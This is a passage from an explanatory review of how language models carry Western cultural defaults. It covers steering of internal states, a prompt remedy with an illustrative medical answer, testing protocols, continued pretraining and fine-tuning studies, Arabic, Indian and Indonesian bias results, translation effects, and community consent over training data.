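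The system sometimes confuses two readings of one character, *lạc* (joy) and *nhạc* (music), even when given a longer passage. All its commentary comes from one Vietnamese scholar, Ly Minh Tuan. He draws on the Chinese philosopher Zhu Xi, but Korean and Japanese interpretations are missing, so a user could mistake one tradition for the whole. Do and colleagues say the design allows for more commentators.

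Only six graduate students tried the system. Four said it helped them learn, and three were positive about its usability. The study didn't compare its answers with those of an ordinary chatbot, so keeping the original term is sensible but doesn't have much evidence behind it yet.

### Steering the internal states

GPT-4o answers "orange" when a user asks in Japanese what color pumpkins are, but correctly answers "green" when the question mentions Japan. Veselovsky and colleagues call this difference the *explicit-implicit localization gap*. They measured it in seven models by comparing English questions that named the country with questions in the local language that did not. The gap was usually more than 10 percentage points and reached 68 for one small model in Bengali. It was smaller in larger models, at 22 points for Gemma 2 27B compared with 35 for Gemma 2 9B.

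The models therefore often contained the local answer and didn't give it unless the prompt named the country. To bring it out without naming the country, the researchers used steering:

1. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in a line such as "I live in Turkey".
2. At one layer, they recorded the model's internal state at the end of each prompt.
3. They averaged the states for the prompts with the line (the set *D*⁺) and for those without it (*D*⁻), and subtracted one average from the other.
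4. While the model wrote its answer, they added this difference *v*, multiplied by a strength α, to its internal state *h*.

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) - \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x) \qquad \tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

Suppose each state contained two numbers instead of thousands. If the average state is (3, 5) with the line and (1, 2) without it, then *v* is (2, 3). With α = 0.5, steering adds (1, 1.5) to each state.

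The table shows the share of Gemma 2 9B's answers that suited the country.

| Country | Local language only | With steering | Country named in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62% | 78% | 88% |
| France | 60% | 67% | 90% |
| Russia | 55% | 74% | 86% |
| Turkey | 56% | 70% | 91% |

Steering closed between 25 and 63 percent of the gap between prompts that didn't name the country and prompts that did. Its advantage was in longer texts, where its stories were more varied and less stereotypical than those from prompts that named the country. Another model judged how stereotypical the stories were, so people from these countries should check those judgments.

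Most of the gain came from questions about typical names and cities. On CulturalBench questions about customs, the share rose only from 75 to 77 percent. Most of the tests offered one American and one local option, so the direction might partly have represented "not American". However, a version with options from several countries gave a similar improvement.

A deployer could build the direction for one concept from pairs of prompts, one where the local category applies and one where it doesn't, then test it on a different concept. This requires access to the model's internal states, which companies don't normally provide for closed models. If the direction is added with too large a scale α, local references may appear where they don't belong, such as in an answer about arithmetic.

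### An answer before and after

The following example is illustrative, and no model wrote it. A woman in London writes: "My mother in Changsha says she has *shenjing shuairuo*. What is it, and what should she do?" The first answer imports a category:

> *Shenjing shuairuo* is an old Chinese term for depression. Your mother may find it easier to talk about her body than her feelings. You could ask her doctor about antidepressants and encourage her to open up.

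The deployer then adds an instruction that names no country or illness:

> If the user gives a term from another language, keep it. Offer two or three glosses and explain what they miss. Where specialists disagree about how the term relates to a standard category, describe the disagreement. Do not infer anyone's feelings or values from their nationality. Mention any danger or treatable illness that the description doesn't rule out. If the answer depends on what the user means, ask them.

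The revised answer might read:

> *Shenjing shuairuo* literally means "weakness of nerves". English-speaking doctors call it "neurasthenia", and "nervous exhaustion" is close, but you can't tell from either term what your mother means. People often use it for tiredness, headaches, poor sleep and trouble concentrating. Some psychiatrists treat it as a form of depression and others as a separate illness. She should see a doctor, because depression, thyroid disease and other treatable conditions can cause these complaints. If she has talked about ending her life, she needs help today. How does she describe the problem, and what does she think brought it on?

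The new answer keeps depression as a possibility and drops the claim that her mother can't talk about feelings. It is also about three times as long, so a reader in a hurry might prefer the first answer. One good rewrite is only weak evidence that the instruction works, because it may fail on other terms.

### Asking the user instead of guessing

Tailoring answers to people's nationality can stereotype them. Plum and colleagues point out that culture influences each person differently and doesn't stop at a country's borders. AlKhamissi and colleagues modeled individual respondents because they saw no single archetype for Egyptians, and *LLMs and Cultural Values* concedes that treating a country as a culture is "a gross simplification".

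A service might guess a user's culture from their language, name or internet address, but a model can react to much less. In tests by Veselovsky and colleagues, adding one local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, greatly reduced the localization gap. A tourist who mentions a Turkish dish could therefore get the answer meant for someone who lives in Turkey, which is a strong objection to guessing.

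A model that never adapts its answers isn't neutral either, because it applies the same default to everyone. In *The Culture Within*, naming the United States changed the models' internal states less than naming any other country, which suggests that their default is close to an American one.

The model can avoid both problems by asking about the user's situation rather than their identity. For a woman in Seoul with a job offer abroad, "Who else would this decision affect?" is a more useful question than "Are you Korean?", and she can answer it without having to represent her country.

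Questions take time, and some users will not want to answer them. Asking makes sense only when different answers would lead to different advice and a mistake would matter. Otherwise the model can cover both cases in a sentence each. The studies of cultural prompting supplied the country in advance, so they don't show how much asking would improve the advice.

### Testing a remedy

A deployer should compare answers from before and after the change, using the same model version and settings:

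1. *Hold some concepts back.* Develop the instruction on neurasthenia and *malu*, for example, and score it on hwabyung, *ren* and others that had no part in its design.
2. *Include controls.* Some should be Western concepts, such as a question about burnout from someone in Leeds, which needs no lecture on culture. Others should contain no cultural cue at all. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoA*, show why. After an earlier correction method, Llama 3.1 8B preferred Western items to Korean ones less often when the text called for something Korean (21 percent of comparisons, down from 47). But the figure fell just as far, from 49 to 22 percent, when nothing in the text pointed to Korea.
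3. *Repeat the runs and vary the wording*, as in the test of a single concept.
4. *Use blind native raters*, again as in that test, and show them the old and new answers in random order.
5. *Count stereotypes.* Record claims about the user that the question doesn't support, and images that recur across runs.
6. *Check accuracy.* Give the model factual and medical questions with known answers, and the planted false passages if it uses retrieval. Count refusals as well.

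Suppose the raters give one verdict for each of 60 held-out concepts and 60 Western controls. All the numbers are invented.

| Set | Passed before | Passed after | Newly passed | Newly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out concepts | 24 | 39 | 20 | 5 |
| Western controls | 54 | 48 | 1 | 7 |

Only the concepts whose verdict changed show whether the remedy helped. If it had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. For the held-out concepts, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 is

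$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{25}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{25} \approx 0.004$$

The improvement is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. The same calculation for the controls gives about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05, but seven new failures against one new pass are still a concern. If most users ask about Western concepts, the instruction could do more harm than good overall. The deployer could apply it only when a question contains a term from another language, then repeat the test with new concepts, because the original ones have now influenced the instruction's design.

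## Correcting the training data and the training

A developer who controls a model's training has four main ways to change what it learns: pretraining a new model on a more balanced corpus, continuing to pretrain an existing model on local text, fine-tuning it on cultural examples, and having local people rate its answers. Only a new model starts without the old skew, but pretraining one costs far more than the other three options.

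### Adding local text

The best evidence that a more balanced corpus would help is correlational. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) traced what OLMo-7B wrote about food and clothing in 110 cultures back to its pretraining data. The model produced more culture-specific items for cultures that were common in the data, and none for some rare ones. It also kept mentioning extremely common items whatever culture the prompt named.

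Giving each language a fair share of the training data does not ensure fair coverage of the places where it is spoken. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used a model to label the cultural content of 5.6 million training examples. In the Portuguese part of the CulturaX dataset, 74 percent of the cultural documents with an identifiable place concerned Brazil and 11 percent Portugal. No African country was in the top five. A developer who added more of this Portuguese data would mostly be adding cultural text about Brazil.

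Most regional developers can't afford to train a model from scratch, so they use *continued pretraining*. They take a finished model and resume next-word prediction on new text. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes the latest models from AI Singapore, a national research program. AI Singapore started with two of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models and trained the smaller on 150 billion more tokens and the larger on 33.5 billion. Training the larger model took 32 processors 187 hours. Renting them at an assumed $3 per processor-hour would cost about $18,000, not counting staff, data, failed attempts and post-training.

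After continued pretraining and post-training, the larger model scored 63.44 on SEA-HELM, a collection of tests in Southeast Asian languages, compared with 49.30 for the original. The smaller model's score rose only from 46.06 to 51.57, although it was trained on more than four times as much new text. The amount of text alone therefore can't explain the difference in improvement. The scores also don't separate the effect of continued pretraining from that of post-training.

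The kind of text matters more for concepts. The developers favored question answering, reasoning, code and translations over ordinary web text. A mixture like this can teach a model to follow instructions in Burmese without showing it how Burmese writers describe grief or authority.

The developers also kept NVIDIA's tokenizer, which splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did. A Khmer text therefore takes up about five times as much of the model's limited context. They concluded that more data can't fully make up for this.

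### Fine-tuning on cultural examples

Fine-tuning needs much less text, and it can teach a model when a local answer is appropriate. Lee and colleagues trained four open models on pairs of contexts. One context contains a cultural cue, such as "A representative Korean dessert drink", and the other, such as "Alone at home, drinking", contains none. For both, the model scores a local item (*sikhye*, a sweet rice drink) and a Western one (espresso). Training then reduces two quantities:

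$$L_{\text{cue}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{s_{\text{local}} - s_{\text{Western}}}{\tau}\right) \qquad L_{\text{no cue}} = \left(\frac{s_{\text{local}} - s_{\text{Western}}}{\kappa}\right)^2$$

Here *s* is the model's score for an item, adjusted for how common the item is. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and τ and κ set the scale. The left-hand quantity shrinks as the score for *sikhye* rises relative to the score for espresso. The right-hand quantity is zero when the two scores are equal. A third term limits how far the model moves from its original preferences when there is no cue.

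Before training, the models preferred the Western item in 43 percent of comparisons where the context called for a local one. After training, they did so in 24 percent, averaged over ten language settings. When the context gave no cue, the trained models preferred the Western item in 50.2 percent of comparisons, which is almost exactly neutral. When Lee and colleagues removed the no-cue objective for Llama 3.1 8B, that model's figure without a cue fell to 37 percent, which means it had begun to favor local items where nothing called for them. With the full method, the same model's scores on five general benchmarks fell by at most 0.38 points.

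The Western preference fell from 47.0 to 3.6 percent for Llama in Korean, but only from 53.3 to 42.3 percent for Gemma 3 12B in Hindi. The method also deals only with names, foods and places, and a model can learn to prefer *sikhye* without learning when Koreans drink it. A developer could try the same design on concepts, with one context in which a patient uses *shenjing shuairuo* and another in which a clinician has already established depression, but writing the pairs would require deciding which answer is right.

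Filtering an ordinary dataset for cultural examples is easier but seems to work badly. Sahu and colleagues started with a dataset of 3.1 million examples, kept the 15 percent that their labels marked as cultural, and fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, on them. Accuracy rose by 0.2 points on NormAd, a test of etiquette, and fell by 5.0 points in mathematics.

They had more success when they kept all the data and attached *markers*, short labels for the place, subject and kind of cultural content. They left the markers off half the prompts so the model also learned to supply them. Accuracy on NormAd was 73.4 percent with markers and 65.4 percent without. On BLEnD, the test of everyday facts, accuracy was a point lower with markers. The markers apparently helped the model use what it had learned, but they can't add knowledge that the data lacks.

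### Local raters

Preference training rewards the answers raters choose, so the raters' categories enter the model directly. This stage now gives the model few chances to learn about culture. Sahu and colleagues labeled 30 percent of medical documents in the pretraining data as cultural, but only 6 percent of medical prompts in a fine-tuning dataset and less than 1 percent in a reasoning dataset.

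The decline is probably smaller than it looks, because the labels cover whole documents from pretraining but only the prompts from later stages. Human annotators also agreed poorly on what counts as cultural (alphas of 0.24 to 0.57). Still, the source of the data makes a difference. About half the prompts in PRISM, a preference dataset collected from an international group of people, had cultural content, compared with 18 percent in UltraFeedback, where an AI model gives the ratings.

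*Do Large Language Models Know Folktales?* (2025) cites an experiment in which models learned a community's everyday moral judgments more accurately when its own members had annotated the data. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) reviews several newer methods and notes that the successful ones often needed native raters or carefully designed supervision.

Neither finding shows who should rate answers about a contested concept. Local raters may disagree. A psychiatrist in Beijing might well prefer an answer that classifies neurasthenia as depression, while a practitioner of Chinese medicine there might reject it. A developer who averages their ratings will probably train the model to give vague answers, so it would be better to reward answers that report the disagreement.

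### Western defaults in Arabic

If English text were the whole problem, models trained only on Arabic should be free of it. Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Having Beer after Prayer?*, tested this with 16 models, several of which had learned from Arabic alone. They took Arabic posts from Twitter, removed a word such as the name of a dish, and compared how probable the models found Arab and Western replacements. (Western here means from Western Europe or North America.) The *Cultural Bias Score* for a prompt *t* is the percentage of pairs in which the Western item *b* beats the Arab item *a*:

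$$\text{CBS} = \frac{100}{N \times M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[P(b_j \mid t) > P(a_i \mid t)\right]$$

Two Arab and two Western dishes make four pairs, and if the model ranks the Western dish higher in one of them, the score is 25. In posts where only an Arab item made sense, a good model should score close to 0. The models, including the Arabic-only ones, averaged between 40 and 65.

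Naous and colleagues call this a preference for Western items, which is too strong for many of the models, since a score of 50 means no preference. The scores were about the same with or without an Arab cue in the post, which is a clearer failure. GPT-4 and Jais, a model built for Arabic speakers, sometimes suggested alcohol even after a mention of Islamic prayer.

The subject matter of Arabic text is part of the explanation. Naous and colleagues trained very simple word-counting models on six Arabic corpora and scored those models too. Arabic Wikipedia scored as the most Western, followed by international news and web pages, while local news and tweets scored as the least Western. Developers usually regard Wikipedia as one of their best sources, but much of the Arabic edition covers Western subjects.

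*On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) found that the language itself contributes to cultural bias. It tested how well models pick out names and places from matching Arabic and English passages. In Arabic, Llama 3.3 70B found 81 percent of Arab locations and 96 percent of Western ones. In English, it found 99 percent of Arab locations and nearly 100 percent of Western ones.

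Many Arab names are also ordinary words. *Makloube* is a rice dish, but the word also means "flipped", whereas "lasagna" written in Arabic letters has no other meaning. The Moroccan town of Ouezzane is spelled the same as the Persian word for "weight", which causes problems for a model trained on both languages. Accuracy was lowest when the tokenizer stored such a word as a single token, and models with very large Arabic vocabularies did worst on these words. A tokenizer can therefore split words too finely, as NVIDIA's does with Khmer, or not finely enough.

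These are correlations, and Naous and Xu used a public web corpus in place of the models' unpublished training data. Still, the results suggest that more Arabic text would not automatically help, because it would also contain more of the ordinary uses. The same problem may affect concepts whose names are also everyday words, such as *malu*, which can mean simple shyness.

### Indian and Indonesian results

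*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six models built for India with six global ones, including GPT-4o. On questions about values and customs, the Indian models were no closer to Indian answers than the global models were. An average American respondent matched Indian values better than any of the Indian models did, and some Indian models did worse than the global model they started from. In a writing experiment with 115 Indians, suggestions from both kinds of model made the writing more Western or more exotic.

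Some of the tests were short, with 46 questions on Indian customs and 29 on etiquette. Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of culturally grounded text, especially pretraining text, but they didn't check this by training a model on such text.

Adding local languages can also bring in local prejudices. Hanif, Azmi and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 pairs of sentences in Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Makasar for *IndoBias*. One sentence in each pair repeats a stereotype about an Indonesian group and the other contradicts it. A model's score is the share of pairs in which it assigns the stereotypical sentence a higher probability, so 50 percent is neutral.

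They then trained a small model from scratch on six mixtures of text. Replacing a fifth of the Indonesian Wikipedia text with Javanese and Sundanese articles raised the score in every language tested. The web-text mixtures mostly showed the same pattern, but the one with the most local-language text scored lower in Indonesian. The model scored 58.5 percent when trained on unfiltered Indonesian web text and 55.5 percent when trained on Indonesian Wikipedia, a difference of about 16 pairs.

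Stereotyping is a different problem from Western skew, and part of the increase may come from the model understanding the language better. A model that doesn't understand Javanese can't tell a stereotype from its opposite and will score near 50. A fluent model that repeats stereotypes is still worse for the people they describe, so a developer who adds local text should measure both kinds of bias.

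### Building on a foreign model or starting from scratch

A paper completed around December 2024 by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, counted 35 language models made for Southeast Asia since 2020. Most were adapted from foreign models, but AI Singapore pretrained the first SEA-LION from scratch, partly to avoid copyrighted text. Even so, 64 percent of its data was English and 13 percent was in Southeast Asian languages. Later versions of SEA-LION adapt existing models, such as Google's Gemma and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3. *Sunflower* (2025) describes Sailor, another regional family, as a continuation of Alibaba's Qwen.

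*SEA-NLI* (2026) comes closest to testing concepts. It asks models to draw inferences that depend on regional knowledge, such as knowing that "mee" means noodles. On the harder questions, SEA-LION v4 27B consistently beat the Gemma model it was built on. It scored 78.4 when the question named the cultural concept and 77.0 when it didn't, so it was not just relying on keywords.

| Model | Starting point | Test closest to culture | Result |
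|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v4 27B | Google's Gemma | Inferences that need regional knowledge | Better than Gemma |
| SEA-LION v4.8 120B | NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 | SEA-HELM, which includes some culture tests | 63.4, up from 49.3 |
| Sailor2 8B | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 | Stereotypes about Indonesian groups | 6.1 points higher than Qwen2.5 on average |
| Six Indian models | Global models, in some cases | Indian values and customs | No closer to India than global models |
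| Jais, first version | From scratch, in Arabic and English | Arab and Western names, foods and places | Made little use of Arab context |
| Apertus | From scratch, about 40 percent non-English | Language of the internal states | Less English than in Llama 2 |

None of these tests measures whether a model distinguishes a contested term from its English gloss. They also can't show whether training from scratch is better than adapting an existing model, because the models differ in size, data and date. A fair comparison would train one model from scratch and adapt another with the same local text. Until someone does that, Jais's results and the first SEA-LION's training data are enough reason not to assume that a model trained from scratch is free of English categories.

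### Translated text carries its categories with it

Developers who lack training text in a language often translate English text into it. Malay translators render "sovereignty" as *kedaulatan*. The Carnegie paper explains that the word's root, *daulat*, referred to a ruler's mystical aura of authority, and that some of this meaning survives in Malaysian constitutional thinking. If a developer translates an English textbook that says a state's sovereignty ends at its borders, the Malay sentence will be grammatical but will use *kedaulatan* to mean control over territory. A model trained on enough such sentences may learn to use the Malay word for the English concept.

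Naous and colleagues suggest that machine translation partly explains the Western content of Arabic web pages, though they didn't test this. Developers also commonly translate training data on purpose. Sahu and colleagues made their 3.1 million fine-tuning examples by translating 50,000 English prompts into 66 languages, and note that translation alone adds no cultural diversity.

The SEA-LION developers used translated sentence pairs to bring the model's representations of different languages closer together. This is useful for most words, but it could strengthen the equation of *kedaulatan* with "sovereignty", which a careful translator would qualify. Their post-training has a similar risk, since a stronger model guides the answers token by token and could pass on its own categories.

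Even newly collected text can contain imported ideas. The Carnegie paper describes communities whose languages had no terms for greenhouse gas emissions, so new terms had to be introduced during data collection. Outside explanations came with the terms, and a later reader could mistake those explanations for the community's own. A developer should at least label translated and commissioned text and keep it separate from what people wrote for each other.

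### Text that contains local frameworks

To change how a model treats neurasthenia, a developer would need Chinese psychiatric journals, manuals of Chinese medicine, case notes used with permission, and patients' memoirs. These would need to span several decades and include people who disagree with each other. Much of this material exists only on paper or in scanned files. Some is already digital, such as the non-English papers that the SciLaD team left out of its training set.

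Quality filters trained on English textbooks may reject a sermon or a village chronicle after it has been scanned, so someone who knows the genre should check a sample of what they discard. Metadata labels can also reintroduce Western categories, as when a developer tags a Balinese chronicle "myth". According to the Carnegie paper, Balinese historical writing has no equivalent of the Western category of fiction, only degrees of veracity connected with how sacred a text is.

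Markers might help here. Instead of "China, medicine", a passage could carry "practitioner of Chinese medicine, Guangzhou, 1995" or "patient's own account". The model could then learn that people use the term in different ways. The results for etiquette don't guarantee that this proposal would work for concepts.

Many languages have little writing to collect. *Sunflower*, which describes a model for the languages of Uganda, reports that its developers had to go beyond web scraping. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024) points out that speech is often the primary form of a language and that some languages have no written form, or several competing ones. Recording healers, elders or court hearings could supply concepts that no archive contains. But a transcript loses tone and gesture, and the transcriber has to choose a spelling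 and sometimes a standard dialect.

A developer could try this first on a small open model, by continuing its pretraining on a few thousand such documents and running the single-concept test before and after. A second copy of the model, trained on the same amount of ordinary text in the same language, would serve as a control.

### Consent and the right to refuse

A person who agrees to tell a story to a researcher has not necessarily agreed to let a company train a model on it. Individual consent may not be enough, because some communities regard a language, or particular uses of it, as collective property. Smart and colleagues warn that collecting such data can repeat colonial practices in which outsiders took what they wanted and kept the benefits. The Carnegie paper adds that data protection laws in Southeast Asia cover personal data but leave a community's cultural knowledge largely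 unprotected.

The paper suggests several alternatives. In a *data trust*, trustees manage the data and have a legal duty to the people it came from. In a *data cooperative*, contributors pool their data and set the terms of use, including any price. Communities could also run models locally, and the paper cites Māori data sovereignty in New Zealand as a working example. All of these are hard to reconcile with open datasets, because no one can recall the copies once the data is released.

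Some knowledge should probably stay out of the training data altogether. A ritual may be open only to initiates, and making an explanation available to anyone who asks a model changes what the ritual is. Removing something from a trained model is also much harder than leaving it out of the corpus. The main objection is that outsiders have often already published their own accounts, so if a community refuses to contribute, the model may be left with only the colonial ethnographer's version. The community could contribute a short statement of what it does not share and why, so that users could at least learn from the model that the subject is restricted.

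### Whose framing replaces the English one

The people who can supply a lot of text are rarely typical. Smart and colleagues note that in many former colonies the official language is spoken mainly by the educated elite, while widely spoken indigenous languages are little used in courts, schools or government. National languages have a similar history. President Suharto's government promoted Indonesian heavily, and most Indonesians do not use it as their main language at home. A model that replaces English categories with Jakarta's may be only a partial improvement for a Sundanese speaker.

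Qwen was the base model for a quarter of the new Southeast Asian models in 2024, and the Carnegie paper raises the question of whether it brings the Chinese government's sensitivities with it. The concern is reasonable because Chinese web text includes state-scripted articles, but each model would need to be tested.

A developer can limit the risk by recording who produced each part of the corpus, capping the share from any one institution, and recruiting raters from groups that disagree. These steps cost money and reduce the amount of usable text. A Malay corpus made up of ministry websites, school textbooks and the national press would be cheaper, but it could be much less English than the corpus it replaces and still contain fewer points of view.
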